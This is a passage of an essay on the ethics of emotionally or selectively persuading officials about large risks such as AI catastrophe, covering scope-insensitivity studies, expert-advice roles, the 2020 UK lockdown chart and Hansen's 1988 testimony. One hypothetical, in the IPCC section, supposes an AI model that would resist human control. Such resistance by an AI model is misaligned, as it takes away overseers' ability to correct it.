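Using emotional framing to correct for scope insensitivity is a form of counter-biasing, which offsets one bias with another instead of helping a person reason without the bias. People counter-bias themselves when they set a watch ten minutes fast because they are always late, but an advocate who frightens an official is doing it to someone else.

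### The bird survey

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a survey about birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay to prevent a harm. Exxon hired researchers to test the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported that the method failed.

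Researchers collected questionnaires from 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The study concerned migratory waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, though people often retell it as a study of seabirds. Each person said how much they would pay for pond covers that would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

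Those figures appear in Carson's critique, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). Carson had led Alaska's survey about the spill, so both sides had worked for a party to the dispute. He points out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared mainly about the population's survival could reasonably have treated all three as small.

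A few huge answers can also distort the averages. When two other researchers gave the questionnaire to 87 people who reasoned aloud, the averages were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the averages rise from $54 to $62 to $88. Carson also counts more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups, and argues that careful survey design can generally avoid scope insensitivity.

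Even in the tidied figures, the amount people would pay rises by only 60% for a hundred times as many birds. Carson replies that economic theory predicts people will pay more for more of a good, but not how much more. That is a fair answer about waterfowl, since someone can want plenty of them without caring much about the last hundred thousand, but it is harder to accept when the numbers are of people.

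Researchers also disagree about what the answers measure. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch thought that people in such surveys are paying for the "moral satisfaction" of contributing to a good cause. On that view, someone who offers $80 hasn't put a price on 2,000 birds. Carson thinks scope-insensitive answers more often come from people who misunderstood the offer or doubted that anyone would deliver it. The wider dispute over contingent valuation continued after the lawsuits. In an ongoing argument with Desvousges and two co-authors, Whitehead (2024) conceded one mistake and defended eleven other alleged mistakes as mostly standard practice.

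The advocate's argument depends on which of these explanations is right. If people care about numbers but their feelings don't reflect them, there is an error to correct. If people are paying for a clear conscience, a more moving leaflet may raise the amount they will pay, but that amount still won't depend on the number of birds.

### Whether officials undervalue large harms

Findings from shoppers in Atlanta may not apply to legislators. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several well-known errors, such as sticking with a failing project because they had already invested in it. But none of the tasks tested sensitivity to scope, so the study shows only that holding office gives little protection against bias in general.

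Toma and Bell (2022) ran a more direct test in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. They showed 191 US federal employees, many of them senior, descriptions of hypothetical programmes, such as one providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. The descriptions said how many people the programme would reach, how long the effects would last, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. Each official then chose the highest cost at which the programme would be worth funding.

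If valuations had kept pace with impact, their elasticity would have been 1, meaning that a 1% rise in impact would raise the valuation by 1%. The elasticity was 0.33 overall and only 0.24 for the number of people reached. A programme that reached ten times as many people was therefore worth only about 1.7 times as much to these officials. (The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* says that doubling the impact raised valuations by 33%. On the fitted curve, the rise would be about 26%.)

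Only 13% of the invited officials took part, and no real money was at stake. They may have had sensible reasons for their answers, since launching a small programme can help an official's career as much as launching a large one. But their valuations became much more sensitive to impact when the researchers presented the same information more clearly, which suggests the officials were not just expressing settled preferences.

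Scope insensitivity could mean that officials undervalue large harms or that they overvalue small ones, and Toma and Bell acknowledge both possibilities. An official who would spend up to $1 billion to prevent 100 deaths and up to $2.5 billion to prevent a million would pay up to $10 million per life in the first case and $2,500 in the second. If all lives count equally, at least one of these figures is wrong, and few people would defend $2,500.

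*Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015), a paper about public policy, describes different standards for valuing lives. The simplest is that all lives count equally, which makes the right response proportional to the number of people at risk. On another, each further life counts for more once the losses threaten a whole group's survival. Extinction would then be worse than its death toll alone would make it, and officials would be undervaluing it even more than the first standard implies. The philosopher John Taurek rejected both ideas. He denied that the value of lives can be added together, and would have tossed a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty, a principle that would be hard to apply in running a health department.

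Dickert and colleagues also compare two disasters from 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. Haiti received roughly nine times as much per person affected. The researchers warn that aid may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan. The earthquake also killed far more people than the floods, so donors may have been responding to the death toll.

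The premise that officials undervalue very large harms is therefore plausible, though the best evidence concerns ordinary programmes. The premise also leaves out probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths. If the official in the example were comparing those two, he would be spending two and a half times as much as he should on the larger harm.

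### What emotion does to a sense of number

Psychologists often describe how people value harms of different sizes with a power function:

value = k × Nᵃ

N is the number of people harmed, k sets how strongly someone reacts in general, and the exponent a sets how much the reaction depends on N. If a is 1, doubling N doubles the reaction, and if a is 0, N makes no difference. The elasticities that Toma and Bell measured are estimates of a.

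*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports an exponent of 0.32 for the death tolls of wars, so a war that killed nine times as many people would seem about twice as bad. The paper gives "about three times", but that would need an exponent of 0.5. The tidied bird figures give an exponent of about 0.1.

With an exponent of 0.1, a harm 10,000 times larger feels only about 2.5 times worse (10,000^0.1 ≈ 2.5). For example, an official might spend $1 billion to prevent 100 deaths but only $2.5 billion to prevent a million. The table shows how several kinds of emotional appeal would change his spending, taking $10 million per life as the correct value.

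| | To prevent 100 deaths | To prevent a million deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 10,000 |
| Before any appeal | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.5 |
| Appeal doubles k | $2 billion | $5 billion | 2.5 |
| Appeal doubles k and halves a | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 1.6 |
| Appeal doubles k for the larger harm only | $1 billion | $5 billion | 5 |

An appeal that doubles k makes the official react twice as strongly to every harm, so his response to the larger harm is still 2.5 times his response to the smaller one. He now spends twice what he should on the smaller harm and 1/2,000 of what he should on the larger. To fully correct his spending on the larger harm, the appeal would have to make him about 4,000 times as concerned.

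Emotion may also lower a, which would worsen scope insensitivity. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, compared valuation by feeling with valuation by calculation. In one experiment, people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. They offered more for four than for one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either when photographs did. Compared with dots, photographs raised the offers for one panda but not for four.

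Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that feeling responds strongly to whether there is anything to save and only weakly to how much. The fourth row of the table has a similar pattern. The appeal makes the official about 60% more concerned about the hundred deaths but hardly changes his concern about the million, which the advocate wanted to correct.

This evidence is not conclusive. Toma and Bell note that laboratory results on ways to improve sensitivity to scope, including this one, have not replicated consistently. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* offers some support, finding that people who rely on feelings are better at ranking options than at judging how far apart they are. If that is right, a frightened official can tell that a million deaths are worse than a hundred but has little sense of how much worse.

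An advocate can reply that she wants officials to worry more about one neglected catastrophe, as in the last row, not to react more strongly to everything. Doubling the official's concern about only the million deaths does reduce the error, and it would win his vote for a worthwhile measure costing $4 billion.

Feeling also seems good at distinguishing something from nothing, which matters if officials are ignoring a danger altogether. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, observes that people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but value the same life less when it is one of many. Compassion can even fall as the number of victims grows. Dickert and colleagues cite the genocide in Darfur, which evoked little public concern, and suggest using vivid descriptions of individuals to keep people emotionally engaged. An official may need to feel something before he will read a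 report about a danger, which is a good reason to use an emotional appeal to get his attention. But he will still need another way to judge the size of the danger.

Some displays are designed to make people feel the size of a number. In 1994 campaigners placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol, one for each American who died from gunshots in a year. If the toll had been 380, the display would have been a hundredth of the size, while a photograph of one victim would have looked the same. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention the shoes as a creative attempt to overcome numbing, but they did not test whether the display changed any representative's mind.

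### Whether officials would endorse the correction

There is some evidence that people accept the principle they fail to follow. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people in Vienna how a charity should distribute up to €5,000 in a village short of food. They mostly preferred giving in proportion to the number of people in need. Then they chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed 105 of 247. About two-thirds of those who answered chose the first, although it would feed three fewer people. An official who made this mistake might thank an advocate for correcting it.

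Other people stand by their choice. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials deciding whether their small country should send clean water to refugees with cholera. The water would save 4,500 people in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. Nearly all the students understood that the number saved was the same, yet 44% said it was better to save people in the smaller camp, and only 42% had no preference. Only a few mentioned the danger of reinfection. An advocate can't assume that officials would agree they were making a mistake.

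An official can also accept a judgment without accepting the method that led him to it. He may agree that a million deaths are 10,000 times as bad as a hundred and still resent the advocate for frightening him when she could have shown him the arithmetic. Her appeal would then fail the endorsement test, and his objection would be fair if a one-page comparison would have worked as well.

An official who discovers that an advocate chose a story to offset his bias may feel used, discount the fear, and go back to ignoring the danger. Similarly, people gave less to Rokia, a single named victim, once they knew that single victims attract more giving. Applying this to officials is conjecture, since the Rokia experiment involved small donations, but an advocate who counts on an official's later gratitude should take the possibility seriously.

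### Whether the advocate would know when to stop

The advocate's feelings are no more sensitive to numbers than the official's. She may have chosen her cause because it moved her, and she can't use her own alarm to judge whether his is in proportion to the risk.

She could try to calculate the correction instead. If an official values a small harm correctly, his concern about a harm 10,000 times larger needs to rise by this factor:

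10,000 ÷ 10,000ᵃ

For an official with an exponent of 0.1, the factor is about 4,000, while for one with an exponent of 0.33, the average in Toma and Bell's experiment, it is about 480. An appeal of the right strength for the first official would therefore be about eight times too strong for the second. Toma and Bell also found that officials with more experience of such assessments were more sensitive to impact, so an appeal strong enough for a new committee member could be far too strong for an experienced one.

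No video will make anyone 480 times as concerned, so the advocate may think she cannot make the official too concerned. This is the most worrying feature of the argument, because if the right level of concern is hundreds of times higher than any she could produce, she never has a reason to stop. The factor of 480 is also correct only if the official has the probability right. An appeal that makes a catastrophe feel worse may also make it feel more likely, and she would have no way to tell which of these changed his vote.

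Other campaigners can use the same argument about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Imagine an official who divides $100 million between two equally serious dangers according to how much each worries him. At first, each gets $50 million. If one campaign doubles his worry about its danger, that danger gets about $67 million. Once the other campaign does the same, each gets $50 million again. The official is now more anxious and no better informed, and neither campaign can tone down its appeals without its cause losing money to the other.

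The danger with the best pictures may get more support than a more serious one. *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (Shafir, 2015) gives the example of Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out and farm workers at risk of skin cancer. People who considered one problem at a time were willing to pay more to protect the mammals than to give the workers free check-ups. When people had to choose between the two, most preferred to help the workers.

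This example should make advocates who fear an AI catastrophe uncomfortable. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to photograph, so if officials set priorities by how much images move them, it would probably rank below many smaller problems. If the danger is as large as these advocates believe, they should want officials to compare dangers directly.

### Helping officials reason without the bias

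On some screens, Toma and Bell showed their federal officials two versions of the same programme side by side, differing in a single respect, such as the number of people reached. This comparison raised the elasticity of the officials' valuations from 0.33 to about 0.59.

Their other aid was an impact calculator. Consider a programme that reaches a million people and makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to take some useful step. One in 100 of the people who take the step because of the programme then gets the final benefit for a year:

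1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years of benefit

A programme costing $3 million would therefore cost $3,000 per person per year. The calculator showed officials this annual cost per person for every possible programme cost. They could already have worked it out from the information they had, but seeing it raised the elasticity to about 0.53. The table shows what these elasticities imply for larger programmes.

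| | Elasticity | 10 times the impact is valued | 1,000 times the impact is valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without an aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times as highly | 10 times as highly |
| Officials with the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as highly | 39 times as highly |
| Officials with a side-by-side view | 0.59 | 3.9 times as highly | 59 times as highly |
| Valuation in proportion to impact | 1 | 10 times as highly | 1,000 times as highly |

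With either aid, officials' judgements are still far from proportional to scale, but both aids raise the exponent, which a general increase in emotion can't do. In a parallel experiment with 500 members of the public, combining the aids roughly doubled the improvement. The gains would probably be smaller in real decisions, because the difference between two nearly identical programmes on one screen is hard to miss, whereas a committee has to compare programmes as unlike as AI testing and flood defences.

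Changing the units can have an even larger effect. In the research on war deaths that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. This nearly removed the insensitivity. But a daily rate leaves out how long a war lasts, so a war that killed a thousand people a day for a week would look as bad as one that did so for ten years.

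An advocate could convert a 1% chance of 10 million deaths over a decade into an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which an official can compare with road deaths. She should add that this is only an average, and that there is a 99% chance that nobody will die in this way and a 1% chance that 10 million will.

Dickert and colleagues collect several other proposals. One is to ask people to value a single life before asking about many, so that they notice when their answers are inconsistent. Another is to require officials to give reasons for inaction as well as for action. A third is for governments to decide in advance how many lives at risk would automatically trigger a response. The Rokia experiment suggests that telling people about the bias is probably not enough.

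An advocate who uses a calculation can choose whichever estimate of AI risk suits her, but the official can see the estimate, ask where it came from and replace it. He can't do the same with fear that an emotional appeal has caused. Using emotion to correct for scope insensitivity is therefore hard to defend when someone could give him a comparison or a calculation instead, though an advocate may still need an emotional appeal to get him to look at it.

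### The argument from high stakes

An advocate who accepts all this can concede that her appeal manipulates officials but still argue that the stakes justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if manipulation is only *pro tanto* wrong, saving many innocent lives might outweigh the wrong.

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a law that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Misleading one legislator to get it passed seems a minor wrong by comparison. If an advocate refuses to do so and loses the vote as a result, other people are left facing the risk that the law would have reduced.

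Shafir strengthens the case by arguing that manipulation is unavoidable. People tip more when a waitress touches their shoulder, and in one study judges' favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then recovered after a food break. He thinks that because something always influences decisions, well-intentioned people who refrain from manipulation leave everyone "at the mercy of those less well-intentioned". An advocate for AI safety could add that AI companies' lobbyists are unlikely to refrain.

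But Shafir uses "manipulation" very broadly. One of his examples is a programme that helped families fill in college aid forms and made students nearly 25% more likely to enrol. Few philosophers would call that manipulation of a kind that needs an excuse. His evidence that context always matters is a good reason to give officials side-by-side comparisons, but not a reason to deceive them.

The figure of 8,000 lives also depends on the law reducing the risk. If the law is just as likely to increase the risk by the same amount, perhaps by pushing development towards less careful companies, its expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes are. An advocate who is certain that her law will help may be wrong, and manipulating officials removes one of the checks that could have caught her mistake.

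Invented numbers can illustrate how much this check can matter. Officials who get honest briefings adopt 60% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Manipulated officials adopt 80% of both, because the technique works equally well for either. Each good proposal does as much good as a bad one does harm. If half of 100 proposals are good, honest briefings result in 30 good and 10 bad ones being adopted, while manipulation results in 40 of each and no net benefit. Manipulation gives better results only if more than three-quarters of the proposals are good.

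An advocate whose evidence would convince an impartial outsider should usually be able to convince officials by showing it to them. If it wouldn't convince an outsider, she has less reason to trust it herself, even if she believes it is much better than most people's. Showing evidence could fail with some officials, such as a committee chair who refuses to look at any because a company has bribed him. Even then, she should first try an honest method, such as taking the evidence to his colleagues or the police.

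The advocate also has to count later votes. Suppose a misleading clip raises her chance of winning today's vote from 50% to 60%, but there is a 30% chance that officials find out. If discovery would cut her chance of winning each of the next ten votes from 50% to 40%, she can expect to gain a tenth of a vote today and lose three-tenths of a vote later. If officials do find out, advocates who never misled anyone may also lose votes, because officials will trust the next warning less.

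Someone who expects a catastrophe within months can reply that later votes don't matter. That would be a serious answer if the law could take effect in time, but most measures in the strongest of December's bills would not take effect for 18 months. After that, regulators would still have to believe the people who report new dangers.

Finally, anyone who thinks the stakes are high can make this argument. Mike Johnson described losing the AI race to China as a threat to every American, so the same reasoning would justify him in misleading his colleagues to stop a testing law. The adults who arranged Nayirah's testimony in 1990 could have said that a country's freedom depended on it. If everyone who can make the argument acts on it, officials will hear manipulative appeals from every side, and the most skilful manipulator will have the advantage, whether or not she is right about the danger.

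Shafir wants "standard checks and balances" to keep well-meant manipulation constructive. In a legislature, those checks depend largely on members questioning what they hear and comparing it with other evidence, which is harder to do when an advocate manipulates them.

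## What advisers and advocates owe to officials

Officials question some speakers much harder than others. Suppose ten research groups estimate how many people an AI-assisted attack would kill. Nine of the estimates fall between 500 and 2,000, and the tenth is 8,000. A campaigner shows a minister a slide with only the highest figure. Because she is a campaigner, he guesses that she chose the worst estimate she could find, and he asks his staff for the others. If the government's chief scientist shows him the same slide, he will probably assume that 8,000 is what experts expect and start planning for it.

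A scientific adviser who presents only selected estimates misleads an official more than an advocate who does the same, because the official trusts the adviser to have compared the estimates already. An advocate may therefore select her material more freely, as long as the official knows that she is an advocate. She still may not show him a figure that she knows is false or out of date.

### Pielke's four roles

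Desmond's *The ethics of expert communication* summarises four roles that scientists can play in policy, which the political scientist Roger Pielke describes in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist reports the state of knowledge. A science arbiter helps officials understand the science but leaves them to think of policies. An honest broker sets out and evaluates several policies and lets officials choose, while an issue advocate pushes for one.

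Pielke compares the four roles to ways of helping a visitor who wants dinner. The advocate takes her to a particular restaurant, and the broker gives her a guide to all of them. The arbiter answers her questions about which ones serve fish, and the pure scientist tells her about nutrition.

| Role | What an official can reasonably assume | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | The speaker isn't trying to influence the decision | A university group that studies how models represent facts |
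| Science arbiter | Someone with the opposite politics would get the same answer | An evaluator reporting how often a model passed a hacking test |
| Honest broker | No serious option is missing | A committee comparing testing rules, licensing and liability |
| Issue advocate | The facts are true, but the speaker chose them to support one side | A group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence |

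Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thinks a committee with varied views is usually a better honest broker than one person. The US Congress used to have a body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports typically set out several options without recommending one. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

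### The projection of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced England's second COVID-19 lockdown. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of several research groups' scenarios for the winter if the government took no further action. In the worst scenario, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, deaths peaked at about 4,000 a day, roughly four times the peak of the first wave.

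That scenario was about three weeks old, and the Cambridge group had since produced lower figures. The scenario implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the true number was in the low hundreds. The government had to correct another slide from the same briefing, cutting the upper end of a six-week projection from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000.

Vallance told a Commons committee that he had presented the chart as an older scenario based on assumptions, and regretted it if this hadn't come across. The former prime minister Theresa May complained in the Commons that to many people it looked as if "the figures are chosen to support the policy". MPs approved the lockdown the same day by 516 votes to 38.

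The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures in the UK, responded on 5 November. It found that the government had not consistently supported its use of data with timely, transparent information, and that this could confuse people and undermine their confidence in the statistics. It wanted the government to publish data, with sources and context, when anyone referred to them in public.

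The lockdown may well have been the right decision. Shorter-range projections suggested that hospitals could fill up within weeks, and in January, after a more infectious variant had spread, the UK recorded more than 1,000 deaths a day. But MPs could have judged the case for lockdown from the shorter-range projections, once those had been corrected. The old scenario added only fear, and it gave opponents of the lockdown a good reason to distrust later charts.

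*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* lists common practices that may fall short of honesty, including giving upper bounds instead of central estimates. A campaign group that wanted a lockdown could have shown MPs the same scenario, provided it gave the date and said that other groups expected fewer deaths. Vallance's audience trusted him to choose the most useful figures, so he also needed a good reason for including this one.

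### Five principles and their trade-offs

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles for scientists who advise policymakers. Scientists should be honest, precise and relevant to their audience. They should also be open about how they reached their conclusions and specify how uncertain those conclusions are. Some of these principles matter in themselves. Others are only means to an end, and scientists may trade these off against one another. They call honesty "intrinsic to science", so an adviser can't give it up to gain something else.

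Their example of a bad trade-off is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Scientists could model two causes of sea level rise, the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers, but not how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea. IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* describes the confusion that followed when the IPCC treated the ice sheets differently from the other causes.

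The main projections gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any future speeding-up of the ice. The report noted this exclusion and said the ice could add another 10 to 20 centimetres, or more. But a planner who designed a sea wall using only the main range would have built it too low if the ice sped up. Keohane and his co-authors worry that incomplete figures like these lead people to underestimate the risk. A wider range that included the ice would have been less precise but much more useful to the planner.

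An institute that tests AI models could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it can measure how often a model breaks into a computer network, but has no good test of whether the model would resist human control. If it reports only what it can measure, a minister may assume the unmeasured risk is zero. The institute should tell the minister that it doesn't know how large this risk is, even though that makes the report less precise.

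By these principles, the 4,000 figure was relevant to its audience, but it came with too little information about its age and uncertainty. No trade-off could justify that, since adding the date to a slide takes only a few words.

### Why transparency rules are not enough

Desmond accepts that advisers should disclose their assumptions, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but argues that no list of such rules can guarantee honest advice. Every message to a decision-maker has to emphasize some information and leave some out. Even an adviser who read out every relevant scientific article would have to decide which ones were relevant.

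He defines expert communication as authoritative science communication that people can act on. These two aims conflict, because the more completely an adviser conveys the state of the science, the harder it is for an official to use. The most usable message would be an order, such as "Close the schools", which conveys no science. Nobody minds when weather forecasters leave out the equations and tell people whether to take an umbrella. But when a hurricane is approaching, the choice of what to emphasize becomes a moral one. Some forecasters stress the worst case so that people prepare, while others warn that people who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore forecasts.

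Desmond distinguishes persuasive framing, which helps people make an informed decision about their own goals, from manipulative framing, which tries to control their decision, for instance by withholding crucial information. He also describes paternalistic messages, in which an expert leaves something out for the listener's own good. If a fire breaks out during a rock concert, for example, the organisers may fear that mentioning it would cause a stampede. They could honestly say that there is no time to explain and ask the crowd to trust them and leave. If they invented a medical emergency instead, Desmond thinks this could count as benevolent manipulation.

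Desmond offers no formula for telling good framing from bad. An adviser has to balance care for what people need against respect for their right to decide, which takes practical wisdom. He acknowledges that critics find this frustratingly vague, but thinks a precise rule would leave no room for judgment.

One of Desmond's own examples suggests that officials need firmer protection. A nuclear physicist notices a radiation leak but can't measure it. Desmond thinks she can warn residents that it is "highly dangerous" without saying that she doesn't know how bad it is, because they obviously care about their health. That may be fair to residents who only have to close a window, but an official deciding whether to evacuate a city needs to know that nobody has measured the leak. This may be the most important fact in the briefing, because a mistaken evacuation can also kill people. The evacuation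 after the Fukushima accident contributed to many deaths, mostly of elderly people.

Scientific bodies can also lose trust by emphasizing the wrong thing. In January 2015, NASA and another US agency announced that 2014 had been the warmest year on record. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, slide 5 of the agencies' press pack showed that this was only probable, but hardly anyone looked there. One researcher calculated that 2014 was more likely than any other year to be the warmest, though the probability was still below 50%. The Associated Press had to issue a clarification.

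### Hansen's 99%

Desmond's main case is James Hansen, who directed a NASA institute that modelled the climate. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, Hansen told a US Senate committee that the planet was warming. People usually remember him as saying he was 99% confident that greenhouse gases were the cause. Desmond and the 1988 news report that the Associated Press (2018) republished both give versions of this statement.

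In the transcript of his Senate testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) applied the 99% figure only to whether the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" in the link to the greenhouse effect but gave no number. He also told the senators that some signs of the greenhouse effect were only beginning to emerge, that they couldn't blame a specific drought on it, and that climate models needed improvement.

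Hansen got the 99% figure from a simple comparison of recent warming with natural variation. In *1988*, from his draft memoir, Hansen (2021) explains that global temperature typically varied by 0.13°C around its 30-year average. The recent warming was about 0.4°C, three times as much. He put the chance of such a large natural fluctuation at about 1%, and concluded that he could be 99% confident of a real trend.

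That last step is weaker than it sounds, because a 1% chance of seeing this much warming without a trend does not mean a 1% chance that there is no trend. If a senator thinks a real trend would produce this much warming half the time, then the warming is 50 times more likely with a trend than without. If she initially put the chance of a trend at 50%, her estimate should rise to 98%, but if she started at 10%, it should rise to only about 85%. The calculation also estimates natural climate variation from 30 years of data, which would miss any slower swings.

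Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone too far. According to ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*, his peers thought he had expressed more certainty than the evidence warranted, and Desmond reports that they criticised him for not conveying the uncertainty in the models. Hansen replied that he was only trying to give "an accurate description of our scientific research". Carbon dioxide had risen from 280 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 350, and he found it inconceivable that this was not affecting the climate. He gave more weight to the basic physics than his critics did, who were more concerned about the lack of direct evidence.

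RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) concludes that Hansen was right when he said in 1988 that scientists had detected greenhouse warming. That doesn't settle whether the evidence available at the time justified so much confidence.

By Desmond's standard, the testimony looks persuasive, not manipulative. The senators heard Hansen's conclusion, his reasoning and several caveats, and could question him. After the hearing, he gave reporters a stronger message, telling one from the New York Times that it was "time to stop waffling so much", a line he had written in advance for the media. Most news stories then wrongly said that he blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. The National Academies observe that after months of coverage that put extreme weather next to stories about the greenhouse effect, an untrained reader could hardly have avoided connecting the two.

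*Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) compares this testimony with Hansen's two earlier testimonies, in 1986 and 1987, which attracted much less notice. Besel credits the difference partly to Hansen's learning to speak to non-scientists. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 38% in 1981 to 79% in 1989, although the heat and drought must have helped.

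Hansen's conduct afterwards is harder to defend. He had told the senators that the greenhouse effect made droughts in the Midwest and Southeast more likely, using a model that he now admits was too crude for the purpose. When a colleague asked him to write a clarification for other scientists, he refused, partly because he disagreed with what his main critic wanted him to concede, and partly because he thought news of even a minor flaw might "spoil any good produced by the testimony". An advocate might reason like that, but the senators had invited Hansen as a scientist, and he owed them a short letter telling them which part of his testimony not to rely on.

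### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same temptation in a 1989 magazine interview. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

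Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence. In *Resources and Population*, the economist Julian Simon even misquoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider (1996) replied that he had been complaining about a media system that leaves no time for caveats. The whole passage doesn't recommend dishonesty, though the sentence about scary scenarios does sound like advice when read alone.

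His remedies work better for officials than for television viewers. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a series of increasingly long written accounts for anyone who wants the details. A minister's staff can read those accounts. He also wanted scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while what to do depends on values. When they give a probability, they should explain whether it comes from data or from their judgment.

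Schneider gave an example of this shortly before he died in 2010, in a televised discussion quoted by Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*. He said he wouldn't take a 10% risk with the planet's life-support system, and immediately added that this was his personal view. A listener could accept his 10% figure and still want to take the risk. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* supports this openness on democratic grounds, because experts who hide their value judgments take decisions away from elected policymakers.

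Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticised Schneider's side of the debate, thinks the bind arises only when scientists try to influence policy, not when they discuss their latest findings. She is right that a scientist with no preferred policy has less reason to hide doubts. But Desmond's dilemma remains, because even an adviser with no preferred policy has to choose what to say when given ten minutes with a minister.

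There is some evidence that being effective and honest can conflict. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two experiments in which British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one. For COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted both messages equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. For nuclear power, they trusted the persuasive message less, but it produced more support. Choosing the balanced message therefore doesn't hurt an adviser whose task is to inform people, but it may lose an advocate votes.

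Some philosophers defend a degree of dishonesty. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, argues that experts may sometimes tell non-experts, including policymakers, something they know is inaccurate if it helps their listeners grasp a more important truth. For example, the ozone layer over Antarctica had become much thinner, but there was never literally a hole in it. Calling it a hole helped people understand the danger, and governments soon agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Similarly, members of a scientific panel may keep their disagreements quiet so that the public doesn't dismiss a well-supported conclusion. Lepoutre limits his defence to complex and urgent matters on which the public is badly informed and other people are actively spreading confusion.

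Lepoutre's argument is weaker for officials than for the public. An adviser talking to a minister in person can explain in a sentence that the ozone "hole" is a thin patch. The minister may also need to know about the disagreement that the panel is hiding. If most of its members expect the sea to rise by half a metre and one expects two metres, the higher estimate could affect how high he builds a wall. And advocates on every side of the AI debate believe that their subject is complex and urgent and that their opponents are spreading confusion, so all of them could claim that Lepoutre's argument applies to them.

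### Who plays which role in AI

ControlAI, which briefed British parliamentarians about the risk of human extinction from AI, is plainly an issue advocate. It asks for regulation, and politicians know this when they accept a meeting. CivAI is harder to classify. It says it wants people to understand what AI can do, which is an educator's aim, but it chooses which abilities to show. Officials who think it is neutral may assume that its demonstrations are typical of current models. It could correct that impression by mentioning dangerous requests that those models refused.

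Evaluators such as METR mostly act as science arbiters. They can tell an official what a model did in a test, and their reputation depends on giving the same answer whoever asks. But they usually rely on AI companies for access to unreleased models, so an official should ask whether the company could limit what they tested or published.

Officials trust government institutes as they would a chief scientist, so the institutes need to be especially careful not to lose that trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported in autumn 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. The center acted as an arbiter in running the tests, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results for advocacy when he announced them, saying they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An official relying on such tests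 should read the methods and results separately from the announcement.

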